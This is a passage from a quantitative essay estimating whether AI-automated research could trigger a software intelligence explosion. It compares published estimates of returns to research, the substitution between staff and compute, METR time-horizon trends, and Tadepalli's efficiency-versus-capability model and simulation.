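| Gundlach and colleagues | training, only gains that are equal at every scale | 1.09 | 0.09 | 0.1 | – |
| Patel and Han | training, small models | 1.57 | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.5 to 0.6 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | training, all gains at growing scale | 2.1 | 0.74 | 0.9 | – |
| Ho and colleagues | training, 2012–2023 | 2.7 | 0.99 | 1.2 | 0.7 to 2.1 |
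| *The Price of Progress* | running cost, best open models | 3.2 | 1.17 | 1.4 | 0.5 to 2.2 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | mostly training | 3.5 | 1.27 | 1.5 | 0.8 to 4.2 |
| Ho, 2026 | training and post-training | 10 | 2.30 | 2.7 | 0.8 to 4.5 |
| MIRI | catching up with earlier models | 16 to 60 | 2.77 to 4.09 | – | 3.2 to 4.8 |

The ranges reflect only each source's uncertainty about A, and they are not strictly comparable, because the sources report intervals of different widths.

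At r = 0.1, each doubling of efficiency requires about a thousand times as much research effort as before to keep the pace constant, so a loop in which AI did all the research would slow down almost immediately. At r = 2.7, each doubling requires only about 30% more effort, while the doubling itself supplies 100% more, so progress would speed up rapidly. The two forecasts assume the same research effort and differ only in how efficiency is measured. For this reason, *Efficiency vs Capability*, which averages several of these estimates, treats the growth rate of efficiency as its most important unknown.

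Neither extreme is a good choice for a loop on fixed hardware. The 0.09 leaves out the transformer, which would have saved a lot of computing power even if training runs had never grown. The 2.30 includes gains that probably came from larger training runs, and some from distillation. It also describes recent years, while the estimate by Ho and colleagues starts in 2012, when research effort may have been growing at a different rate from the 0.86 used here. The calculation should use the rate at which a frontier model becomes cheaper to run at constant ability and on constant hardware. *The Price of Progress* comes closest to measuring that rate, and its range for r extends well above and below one.

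Replacing threefold growth with tenfold roughly doubles r, which makes an explosion look more likely. Existing models of the feedback loop leave out the part of that growth that came from larger training runs, and allowing for it makes an explosion look less likely. Ho judged the second correction to have the stronger effect and concluded that an explosion was less likely than previously thought, but still gave about a 15% chance to something as extreme as a 100,000-fold gain in software efficiency within a year.

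## What counts as research effort, and can people be separated from computing power?

Nobody records research effort directly, so people who estimate r use staff numbers, published papers or budgets instead. These records don't have to be complete. If a count misses half of all researchers every year, it still grows at the same rate as the total, and the estimate of r doesn't change. The estimate is too high if the missing effort grows faster than the counted effort, and too low if it grows more slowly.

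### Four measures of effort

The simplest measure is headcount. Total staff at the leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite, and Whitfill and Wu found similar growth at OpenAI and Anthropic between 2022 and 2024. If efficiency triples each year, twofold growth in staff implies an r of 1.6 and threefold growth an r of 1.0. These headcounts include sales, legal and product staff. Whitfill and Wu assume that researchers remained a constant fraction of the total, but OpenAI and Anthropic were becoming large commercial businesses, so their other staff may well have grown faster. If so, research staff grew more slowly than total headcount, and these estimates of r are too low.

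Headcount also treats all researchers as equal. A company that doubles its staff every year probably can't keep hiring people as good as its first employees, which would also make the estimate of r too low. AI assistance has the opposite effect. If researchers get more done each year because their coding models improve, effort grows faster than headcount and the estimate of r is too high. Whitfill and Wu assume that AI added nothing to research labour before 2025, which they consider safe up to 2023 and borderline for 2024. Extending that assumption to the present would certainly not be safe. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months.

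Counts of papers or authors cover a whole field, including universities, but miss much of the work inside companies, so they probably give too high an r, as with Ho and Whitfill's 1.89 for language models. Their 0.96 for OpenAI is based on one company's inputs, which leaves out academic effort. They note that private companies own a growing share of the world's large chip clusters and that the academic share of notable models has shrunk. Academic effort has therefore probably grown more slowly, which would make 0.96 too low. They could not correct for this because nobody knows how much computing power academics used each year. The correction might also be small, since ideas from outside the leading companies may not work at the scale of the largest models.

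How broadly the field is defined can matter even more. As with chess programs, a narrow group usually grows faster than a broad one and gives a lower r. The broadest group one might count is everyone who writes software, which grew by about 7% a year according to Forethought. If efficiency triples each year, that implies an r of about 16. Nobody proposes this value, because most programmers do nothing for language models. But AI companies rely on chips, programming tools and mathematics that other people developed, and the effort behind those grew more slowly than the companies' own staff.

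Budgets cover people and equipment together. To turn spending into effort, one has to subtract the growth of input prices:

g_R = g_spending − g_prices

Bloom and colleagues measured research effort by dividing spending by wages. This is hard to defend for AI companies because, as Cunningham and colleagues point out, computing quickly gets cheaper while staff do not. Suppose research spending triples in a year, wages rise by 5%, computing becomes 30% cheaper, and two thirds of the budget goes on computing. Deflating by wages alone gives effort growth of 1.05 log points. An index that weights both prices by their share of the budget falls by 0.22 log points, which gives effort growth of 1.32. If efficiency grew by 1.1 log points, r is 0.83 with the weighted index and 1.05 with wages alone. No ready-made price index suits AI research, and outsiders have hardly any figures that follow a company's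 research spending over several years.

Cunningham and colleagues also derive a measure that needs no price index, an average of input growth rates weighted by spending:

g_R = S_L · g_L + S_E · g_E + S_K · g_K

Here L is research staff, E is experimental compute and K is the inference compute that runs AI researchers. Each S is an input's share of research spending. As in Ho and Whitfill's estimate, the shares stand in for elasticities, which assumes that the last dollar spent on each input buys the same amount of research.

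A company that can't get all the chips it wants at the going price does not meet this condition, and computing power contributes more to its research than the spending share suggests. Because computing power has tended to grow faster than staff, giving it too little weight leads to an underestimate of the growth of effort and an overestimate of r. Outsiders also know little about the shares and nothing about S_K. In their own calculation, Cunningham and colleagues ignore K and assume that staff and experimental compute both triple each year, so the choice of weights doesn't affect the result. With efficiency also tripling each year, r is exactly one.

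Even with good American data, the choice of effort measure can move the estimate of r from above one to below it. Growiec, McAdam and Mućk (2023), in *R&D Capital and the Idea Production Function*, assembled US growth rates for 1968 to 2019. If the stock of ideas is measured by the number of patents in force, which grew by 2.4% a year, the naive method gives an r of 1.15 when effort means research staff and 0.98 when it means spending divided by wages. An average of staff and research capital, with a weight of one third on capital, gives 0.95, and spending adjusted only for inflation gives 0.73.

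Progress also follows effort with a delay. The delay matters when growth in effort has recently sped up, but not when effort has grown at a steady rate for years, because then last year's effort grew as fast as this year's. Suppose a company's research staff grew by 50% a year until 2022 and by 100% in 2023, and research takes a year to produce results. The progress of 2023 then comes from effort that grew by 50%, so dividing that progress by the growth rate for 2023 makes the estimate of r about 40% too low. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) allows three months between a company's research spending and the release of the resulting model, but some of the ideas in that model may be years older.

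### How much computing power goes into experiments

Denain and Wu found that final training runs, which produce the released models, took 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024. The share was 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, both Chinese companies. The rest, between 77% and 90%, paid for experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that the companies never released. Epoch AI had calculated the OpenAI figure from reports of the company's total computing costs and its own estimates of the released models' training costs. MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their research spending when they went public in January 2026.

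Experiments use chips less efficiently than a large training run, so their share of the actual computation is lower than their share of spending. The category is also broad, covering everything except the final runs. The larger problem for estimating r is that one year of data gives no growth rate, so people use the growth of all computing power instead. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips grows 3.3-fold a year, or 1.19 log points. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. Both figures include chips that serve customers. If customers use a growing share of the total, experimental compute grows more slowly than the total, and r is higher.

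### Why the past does not reveal labour's share

Even perfect records of staff and computing power would leave a harder problem. The two have grown together, so past progress could owe a lot to either. Automation would break the pattern, because a company could run many more AI researchers while its stock of chips for experiments stayed the same. To see what this does to the threshold for r, write research effort as

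R = L^s · E^(1−s)

where L is research labour, human or artificial, E is experimental compute, and s is labour's share. This is the Cobb-Douglas function, with s equal to one minus the ε in Ho and Whitfill's formula. With E fixed and AI supplying all the labour, R rises in proportion to A^s, and the Jones law becomes

g_A = θ · A^(−β) · A^(sλ) = θ · A^(sλ−β)

Growth accelerates if sλ is greater than β, or equivalently if r is greater than 1/s. If the labour share s is one third, r must exceed 3, which is Ho and Whitfill's threshold. At that share, doubling the number of AI researchers raises effort by only 26% (a factor of 2^(1/3)). If r is 1.2, effort would have to rise by 78% for A to keep growing at the same rate after doubling once.

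One third is a reasonable guess for labour's share. OpenAI's spending implies roughly that figure, and Cunningham and colleagues cite a separate estimate that salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a leading model. But we can't confirm the guess from past progress, because every row of the following table fits Ho and Whitfill's growth rates for OpenAI exactly (1.1 log points a year in efficiency, 0.85 in staff and 1.3 in computing power).

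| Labour's share s | r implied by the past | r needed with chips fixed | Implied r divided by needed r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.96 | 3 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 1.02 | 2 | 0.51 |
| 0.84 | 1.19 | 1.19 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.29 | 1 | 1.29 |

The implied r rises by only about a third from top to bottom, but the forecast changes from a loop that fades quickly to one that accelerates. Narrowing the range of r would require data from a period in which one input grew without the other, rather than more years of the same kind of data. A trial could create such a period by giving researchers randomly chosen amounts of computing power. Studying how companies changed their mix of inputs when prices changed might also help.

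### How easily one input replaces the other

The Cobb-Douglas function has a further assumption built into it, which concerns the elasticity of substitution, σ. This is the percentage by which a cost-minimising company raises its ratio of computing power to staff when staff become 1% more expensive relative to computing power. In the Cobb-Douglas function σ is always one. The constant-elasticity-of-substitution function allows other values:

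R = [s · L^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−s) · E^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

L and E are measured here relative to their present levels, so s is labour's present share. If σ is above one, the inputs are substitutes, and enough labour can make up for any shortage of computing power. If σ is below one, they are complements, and adding labour alone cannot raise effort above 1/(1−s)^(σ/(1−σ)) times its present level.

Whitfill and Wu derive when a loop running on fixed chips would lead to an explosion. If σ is above one, labour's share rises towards one as AI researchers multiply, so the r needed for an explosion falls towards one. If σ is below one, labour's share shrinks towards zero, and eventually no r is high enough. The exception is a negative β, which would mean that ideas become easier to find as A rises. A fixed number of human researchers could then already produce an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find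 implausible.

The next table shows how the threshold moves when labour's share starts at one third.

| σ | r needed at the start | r needed with 10 times the labour | r needed with 1,000 times the labour | Ceiling on effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.03 | none |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | none |
| 0.83 | 3 | 4.2 | 9.0 | 7.6 times the present level |
| 0.75 | 3 | 5.3 | 21 | 3.4 times the present level |

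If λ is below one, the maximum speedup in progress is smaller than the maximum increase in effort. At λ = 0.6, if effort can increase at most 7.6-fold, progress can become at most 3.4 times as fast.

### Opposite answers from the same four companies

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ for AI research itself. They collected data on OpenAI, Google's DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, which gave them 27 yearly observations. They took staff numbers from PitchBook, a business database, and the price of computing from rental rates for the chips each company had probably used. Wages came from the accounts of DeepMind and OpenAI where possible, and otherwise from job advertisements and salary websites. Their only data on experimental compute was a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and they assumed that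 this ratio held for every company in every year.

Their method relies on relative prices. If a company minimises its costs and the constant-elasticity function is right, then

ln(E/L) = σ · ln(w/p) + constant

where w is the wage and p the price of computing power. If staff become ten times as expensive relative to computing power, a company with σ = 0.5 will use 3.2 times as much computing power per employee, and one with σ = 2.58 will use 380 times as much. A regression of the input ratio on the price ratio therefore gives σ directly.

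The estimate of σ was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which makes staff and computing power good substitutes. Whitfill and Wu then tried another version, in which research needs experiments close in size to the largest training runs. They replaced E in the formula with the number of such experiments a company can run, which is proportional to experimental compute divided by training compute. This version gave a σ of −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The model doesn't allow negative values, but zero is well within the margin of error, and at zero additional researchers achieve nothing without additional experiments.

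The same behaviour can support both answers. Suppose a company's wages stay constant while the price of computing power halves. The company keeps its staff and doubles its spending on computing power, so it gets four times as much. Computing power is now half as expensive relative to staff, and the company uses four times as much per employee, so σ is 2. But suppose its largest training run also grows fourfold. An experiment of that size now costs twice as much as before, and the company still runs the same number per employee. Its mix of staff and experiments did not respond to the higher price, so σ is zero.

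Whitfill and Wu do not claim to know which version is right. The version with raw computing power has somewhat better data. But if it were correct, adding training compute to the regression should not have changed the estimate of σ, which fell from 2.58 to −0.10.

The assumed ratio is a bigger problem for the version with near-frontier experiments. If experimental compute is always a third of training compute, the number of these experiments is the same for every company and year, and Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this could make their estimate badly wrong. The fact that the regression explains 98% of the variation is not reassuring, because the same training figures appear on both sides of the equation.

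Epoch AI's later breakdown for OpenAI puts research compute at about nine times the cost of final training runs. That looks very different from one third, although the press report may have counted many experimental runs as training. The size of the ratio does not affect the estimate of σ, because the regression's constant absorbs it, but a change in the ratio over the years would. With only four companies, most of the variation comes from all of them scaling up over time. A company that expects its research to succeed may also raise wages and buy chips at once, so prices are not an independent cause of the mix of researchers and compute. The answer depends on what counts as an experiment, and these data can't settle the value of σ.

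### Would a shortage of experiments stop the loop?

Tamay Besiroglu, who co-wrote the Stockfish estimate, has argued that hardware and research labour are complements. He points out that software and hardware have improved at similar rates, in AI and in other kinds of computing. One possible explanation, given in Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, is that faster computers make better algorithms easier to find. The similar rates are a good reason to think that hardware contributes to software progress, but they are weak evidence about σ. Faster growth in hardware would also speed up software under the Cobb-Douglas function, and rising investment could have driven both trends.

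Estimates of σ from other fields tend to be below one. In a 2025 article, Epoch AI used a figure of 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing, and argued that at this value a software-only acceleration would fade before efficiency had improved tenfold. Growiec and colleagues studied research itself, which is a closer comparison. They measured output by patent applications, and their preferred estimates of σ between research staff and research capital, which includes everything from ordinary computers to the Large Hadron Collider, are between 0.7 and 0.8. They conclude that the United States has suffered from a scarcity of research capital rather than from ideas becoming harder to find. This would imply a value of β more favourable to a feedback loop, but also that a fixed supply of chips would constrain the loop.

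The estimate by Growiec and colleagues is less certain than its narrow range suggests. They could not observe how the productivity of staff and capital changed over time, so they had to assume a pattern for each. σ ranged from 0.74 to 2.5 across the patterns they tried. They prefer the versions in which the productivity of capital moves in long swings, because these fit the data much better. The estimate also has the weaknesses of any measure based on patent counts.

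In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), Davidson gives the fullest reply to the bottleneck argument. He expects σ to be higher in AI research than in manufacturing. Estimates from ordinary industries come from periods in which the ratio of labour to capital changed by a factor of about two, whereas the loop would change it by several orders of magnitude. Longer-term studies tend to find higher values, perhaps because firms develop methods that suit the inputs they have. Firms need years to do this, but Davidson thinks fast AI researchers might reorganise their work within days or weeks.

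The usual estimates also cover only the effect of adding workers, while the loop would produce better researchers as well as more of them. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every employee were as good as the company's best instead of its median. The median answer was a factor of six, though eight guesses are not much evidence.

Davidson chooses his value for σ by considering the limit on the speed of progress that different values imply. If labour's share is one half, a σ of about 0.7 would cap progress at about six times its current speed, even with an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers. He finds any limit below ten implausible and is doubtful about limits below 30, because such researchers could design much better experiments, stop unpromising ones early and optimise every part of the software. He therefore puts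 σ between about 0.83 and one. In that range, computing power would hardly slow the loop at first, but it could become a constraint once AI labour was around 100,000 times the human contribution.

This reasoning depends on an intuition about the maximum speed and on labour's share. If the share is one third instead of one half, a σ of 0.83 gives a limit of 7.6 instead of 32, and σ would have to be about 0.89 to allow a thirtyfold speed-up. Someone who trusts the spending data more than the intuition could just as well conclude that the maximum speed is low, and Davidson grants that a sceptic could argue this.

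His most important argument is that research needs experiments rather than computing power itself. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Doubling A therefore doubles both labour and experiments, so research effort also doubles, whatever the value of σ, and the threshold for r is again one.

However, experiments that need less compute must then also have added to research effort in the past. On Ho and Whitfill's figures, the number of experiments grew by 1.3 + 1.1 = 2.4 log points a year. With labour's share at one third, this lowers r from 0.96 to 0.58. The argument makes the loop stronger overall, because the threshold falls by more than r does, but r is still below the threshold.

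A sceptic may answer that only experiments near the size of the largest models are informative. Better algorithms do not reduce the computing power these experiments need, because companies also use them to make the largest models better. Davidson replies that companies may be able to extrapolate from smaller and smaller experiments. He adds that the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen over the past ten years, because the largest training runs have grown faster than the total supply of chips. If such experiments were the bottleneck, progress should have slowed, and it has not. This is a strong objection to a σ near zero, which Whitfill and Wu found for experiments of this kind, but a weaker one to a σ of 0.7, because the growth in research staff could then have made up for the missing experiments.

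The table compares these views of what an experiment is. Every row uses the same figures for OpenAI, a labour share of one third, and the Cobb-Douglas function. The last row assumes that the number of near-frontier experiments has stayed constant.

| What counts as the experimental input | Yearly growth (log points) | r implied by the past | r needed with chips fixed | Implied r divided by needed r |
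|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 1.3 | 0.96 | 3 | 0.32 |
| Experiments on models of fixed ability | 2.4 | 0.58 | 1 | 0.58 |
| Near-frontier experiments | 0 | 3.9 | 3 | 1.29 |

The estimates show an acceleration only when compute is measured by the number of near-frontier experiments it can run, which is the measure sceptics prefer. Under this measure, growth in staff must explain all past progress, as in Davidson's reply to Greenblatt. The result holds only while σ, the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute, is close to one. If σ is well below one, the feedback loop soon reaches a ceiling.

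It is also uncertain how far AI researchers could rely on small experiments. Josephson reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the algorithms that improve large models most also take the most computing power to find and test. This is a problem for Davidson's suggestion, though directed technical change might reduce the problem if computing power stopped growing.

Davidson answers more generally that not every route to better AI needs large experiments. A company might improve the software around its models, or use them to generate better training data, and one successful route would be enough. He gave a 10% to 40% chance that efficiency gains alone could raise effective training compute 100,000-fold in under a year, despite the bottlenecks.

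## Does it matter whether AI gets cheaper or becomes able to do more tasks?

The Jones law treats researchers as interchangeable, so enough weak researchers can always match a strong one. Karthik Tadepalli of the research organisation GovAI rejected this assumption in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026). In Tadepalli's model, research consists of many tasks, such as writing code, checking training runs and deciding what to try next, and progress needs all of them. AI can do some of these tasks, and running more copies doesn't help with the rest. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is the amount of work it does on those tasks per unit of computing power.

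These definitions differ from everyday usage. If a model starts to write better code at the same cost, most people would call it more capable. Here the improvement counts as efficiency, because AI could already write code. Capability rises only when AI becomes able to do a new task.

### Why research needs both

The model combines human and AI labour with a version of the constant-elasticity function:

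R = [α^(1/σ) · X^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−α)^(1/σ) · L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

L is human research labour and α is the share of tasks that AI can do. X is AI labour in units of one human researcher, and equals the stock of chips multiplied by efficiency. The elasticity σ now describes how easily work on one task makes up for missing work on another. Tadepalli sets it at 0.61, a value from an Epoch AI model of automation. The formula applies while each automated task gets more labour than each human one. Otherwise, some people move to the automated tasks, and R is L + X.

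The following table shows the research effort that the formula implies at σ = 0.61, as a multiple of what the human staff would supply alone.

| Share of tasks AI can do | 10 AI researchers per human | 1,000 AI researchers per human | Unlimited AI researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.3 | 5.8 | 5.9 |
| 90% | 11 | 207 | 366 |
| 99% | 11 | 959 | about 134,000 |

If AI can do half the tasks, a hundredfold increase in AI labour raises effort only from 4.3 to 5.8, because people still have to do the other half. Economists call this the Baumol effect. The last column shows the upper limit that human work places on effort, L · (1−α)^(−1/(1−σ)).

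Making AI able to do more tasks also raises research effort only up to a limit. With ten AI researchers per human, effort stops rising at 11 times the human-only level, once AI can do about 91% of the tasks. Beyond that point, the same AI labour has to cover more tasks. On a fixed stock of chips, only greater efficiency can increase the number of AI researchers.

To turn this into a condition for acceleration, let Q be the general level of AI technology, which takes the place of A in the Jones law. When Q rises by 1%, efficiency rises by η% and the share of tasks that only people can do falls by μ%. The ceiling then rises by μ/(1−σ)%. In the long run, research effort can grow only as fast as the slower of AI labour and the ceiling, so a self-sustaining acceleration requires both

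r_E = λ · η / β > 1

r_C = λ · μ / ((1−σ) · β) > 1

The efficiency ratio r_E is the familiar returns to research, with efficiency measured by the computing power needed to run models. The capability ratio r_C is the number of times the ceiling doubles for each doubling of research effort. The smaller ratio determines the outcome. If r_C is 0.8, growth eventually slows whether r_E is 1.5 or 10.

Most earlier models start from the point where AI does all the research. In this model, people always do some of the tasks, and growth can still accelerate if their share shrinks fast enough. This helps with estimation because the speed of automation is easier to observe today than the effects of full automation.

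In balanced growth, both ratios can again be written with growth rates:

r_E = g_efficiency / g_R

r_C = g_α / ((1−σ) · g_R)

Here g_α is the rate at which the human-only share shrinks. This applies the naive method twice, so both ratios may be too high if AI research has not yet reached balanced growth.

### The efficiency estimate

Tadepalli puts the growth of efficiency at 0.92 log points a year and the growth of research effort at 0.86, based on staff numbers at leading companies:

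r_E = 0.92 / 0.86 ≈ 1.07

Each doubling of research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, slightly more than the factor of two needed to keep growth steady. The r_E of 0.92 is a weighted average of four published estimates, with half the weight on the one based on the falling cost of running models. Another of the four, 0.09, leaves out gains from the transformer. Dropping it and rescaling the remaining weights would raise r_E to 1.26.

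The denominator also has problems. Staff numbers have grown at this rate since late 2022, while the estimate from running costs covers only April 2024 to November 2025. The calculation also leaves out the help researchers got from AI in those years, so both ratios may be too high.

### The capability estimate

Nobody has published a list of AI research tasks that shows which ones AI can do. Anthropic sorted its own research into 378 categories and rated how far AI had automated each, but it released only totals. Tadepalli therefore inferred the automated share from time horizons.

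A model's time horizon is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes with 50% probability. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). METR times skilled people on software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks and has AI models attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from the time people needed, and finds where the curve crosses 50%.

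The calculation goes from horizons to r_C in four steps.

1. **Horizon growth.** METR (2026) estimated that the horizon of the leading models had doubled every 131 days since 2023, or 1.93 log points a year.
2. **Software's share.** Some of this growth came from larger training runs, which a loop on fixed chips would not have. Tadepalli attributes 46% to software, which leaves 0.88 log points.
3. **Automated tasks.** Suppose AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and no task that is longer. The human-only share is then the share of working time that goes into longer tasks. Tadepalli assumes that this share follows a Pareto distribution, which means that it falls in proportion to h^(−k) as the horizon h grows. With k = 1.31, each doubling of the horizon automates 60% of the work that people still do. If people did 50% of the work at a horizon of four hours, they would do 20% at eight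 hours and 8% at sixteen. The human-only share shrinks by 1.31 × 0.88 ≈ 1.16 log points a year.
4. **The ceiling.** Dividing by 1 − σ, or 0.39, gives the growth of the ceiling, about 2.97 log points a year. Dividing that by the growth of research effort gives r_C.

In one line, with s for software's share and g_h for horizon growth:

r_C = (k · s · g_h) / ((1−σ) · g_R) = (1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93) / (0.39 × 0.86) ≈ 3.45

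(The rounded inputs shown here give 3.47.) Each doubling of research effort raises the ceiling about 11-fold, far more than the doubling the condition requires. Actual research would grow much less, because it approaches the ceiling only when AI labour is practically unlimited.

### How far to trust the capability estimate

The Pareto distribution is based on very little data. Tadepalli estimated k from 96 tasks for which METR had measured human times, and only the 15 tasks longer than four hours determine its value. The longest took 18.5 hours. METR's suite had 31 tasks estimated to take eight hours or more, but people had been timed successfully on only five. The data include no research projects that take weeks or months, so the calculation relies on the assumption that the same pattern holds for them.

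The value of k also depends on where the tail begins. Fitting all tasks above one hour gives 0.52 instead of 1.31. Tadepalli's highest value, 1.87, comes from a study of open-source developers, but that study asked for tasks of at most two hours, so it contains too few long ones. METR chose its tasks to test AI systems, and they may not reflect how a research company spends its time. With the other inputs unchanged, r_C would fall below one only if k were below 0.38, meaning that each doubling of the horizon automated less than 23% of the remaining work. This seems possible if much of the work consists of long projects that people cannot easily split up.

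The second doubtful assumption is that task length alone determines what AI can do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Results on real research tasks vary in a similar way. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help. They did well at checking training runs but failed at 75% of complex programming tasks related to inference.

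If AI fails at some kinds of work however short the task, longer time horizons will not automate that work. Judgement is the most likely example. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. If 5% of research always needed people, the human-only share would stop shrinking, so the capability condition would eventually fail. But at σ = 0.61, the ceiling on research effort would be about 2,000 times what the human staff could supply, so a long acceleration could come first. At σ = 0, the ceiling would be only 20 times what the staff could supply.

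AI also completes some tasks with some human help. Fortune (2026) reports that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks at OpenAI still needed at least one human intervention. The model has no category for such tasks, and counting them as fully automated would exaggerate how much human work AI has replaced.

Time horizons on METR's tasks are much longer than those in everyday research. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) found that, at 80% reliability, horizons estimated from benchmarks were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant gap would not affect r_C, because the formula uses only the growth rate. However, Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark trend predicted. This matters more because slower growth would lower r_C, though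 four months is a short period and Naam had to infer the benchmark horizons from general capability scores. With the other inputs unchanged, r_C would fall below one if the horizon in real research took more than about 15 months to double.

The growth rate on METR's own tasks is more certain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, while the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3. METR may have timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested. The choice of tasks affects the doubling time more. The same METR update that gave a doubling time of 131 days found 165 days with the older set of tasks.

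Equal growth in the horizon may also not mean equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes in April 2025. If horizons doubled every 131 days, those of the leading models were below 30 minutes until about the summer of 2024, so the fast growth since 2023 may partly reflect how easy progress is in that range. METR also warns that its current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, which makes it hard to check whether the trend has continued.

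The estimate of software's share of horizon growth also assumes that a model's effective compute determines its horizon. Tadepalli compares 1.27 log points a year from algorithmic progress with 1.50 from larger training runs, which gives software a 46% share. The efficiency condition instead uses 0.92 for algorithmic progress. The two figures can differ because one describes training and the other mainly describes running models, but using 0.92 in both places would lower the share to 38% and r_C to about 2.9.

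Nobody has directly estimated σ, or how well AI researchers can make up for missing human work across research tasks, so Tadepalli borrows a value from models of the wider economy. The next table changes one input at a time, setting horizon growth to the slower rate that METR found for the whole period from 2019 to 2025 and each of the others to the lowest value that Tadepalli considers.

| Input | Main calculation | Less favourable value | Resulting r_C |
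|---|---|---|---|
| Tail of task lengths, k | 1.31 | 0.52 | 1.4 |
| Horizon doubling time | 131 days | 196 days | 2.3 |
| Software's share of horizon growth, s | 0.46 | 0.31 | 2.3 |
| Substitution between tasks, σ | 0.61 | 0 | 1.3 |
| All four together | – | – | 0.24 |

No single change brings r_C below one, but setting both k = 0.52 and σ = 0 lowers it to 0.53. So 3.45 is a reasonable central guess with a good deal of room for error. Both that judgment and every value in the table depend on task length being a fair guide to what AI can do.

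### What the simulation shows

To combine these uncertainties, Tadepalli drew a random value for each of the six inputs from a range of plausible values, 200,000 times, and calculated both ratios for every draw.

| Ratio | Median | 95% interval | Draws above one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency, r_E | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability, r_C | 2.01 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| The smaller of the two | 0.99 | 0.44 to 2.21 | 49% |

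The median of r_C is well below 3.45 because the ranges for k and σ extend further below the main values than above them. Both conditions hold in 49% of draws. In 37%, only the capability condition holds, so efficiency prevents the acceleration. The reverse happens in 7%, and neither condition holds in the remaining 7%. Efficiency has the lower ratio in 80% of draws, so it is the more likely bottleneck.

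Tadepalli then calculated how much of the variance in whether a draw produces an acceleration would disappear, on average, if one input were known exactly. Knowing the growth rate of efficiency would remove 45% of the variance. Among the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth, none produces an acceleration, compared with 85% among the fifth with the fastest. Knowing the growth of research effort would remove 11%, and knowing any one of the other four inputs would remove 2% or less.

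Knowing all five other inputs would remove only 24% of the uncertainty. The remaining 31% depends on how the inputs combine. For example, efficiency growth of 0.9 is enough if research effort grows by 0.8 a year, but not if effort grows by 1.0, so knowing either number alone does not settle the answer.

This is a good argument for measuring efficiency better, but the simulation ranks only the uncertainties it includes. The inputs to the capability ratio look unimportant because their ranges usually keep that ratio above one. The simulation leaves out the possibility that AI keeps failing at certain kinds of research, or that the Pareto pattern does not hold for projects lasting months. If either is a serious possibility, better data on which tasks AI can do would be more useful than the analysis suggests.

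For the same reason, 49% is not the probability of a software intelligence explosion, as Tadepalli also stresses. It is the share of draws from ranges that Tadepalli chose to cover the published estimates, and the calculation leaves out the chance that the model is wrong. Other reasonable choices would change it considerably. For instance, leaving the 0.09 out of the average for efficiency growth would raise the share of draws that meet the efficiency condition from 56% to about 70%. The data also come from years when companies were rapidly adding chips, while the conditions are for a fixed stock of chips.

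Tadepalli concludes from the ranking that a government could prevent an explosion by limiting efficiency growth and leaving capability alone, since both conditions are necessary. At the central estimate, lowering r_E by about 6% would be enough, but that figure is small only because the estimate is so close to one. At the upper end of the interval, r_E would have to fall by 60%.

### What the model leaves out

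The only computing power in the model is the inference compute that runs AI researchers. It leaves out the compute used for experiments, so a shortage of chips for experiments cannot slow progress in the model. If this compute were added, growth could slow even when both ratios are above one. Tadepalli describes the paper as a theory of AI labour and does not claim to cover every role of computing power.

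The model also excludes full automation, because the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks towards zero but never reaches it. If AI took over every task, the human ceiling and the capability condition would both disappear, and research labour would depend on efficiency alone, as in the simple model. A high r_C is therefore most informative about the period when people still do some essential work, which some forecasters expect to last only a few years.

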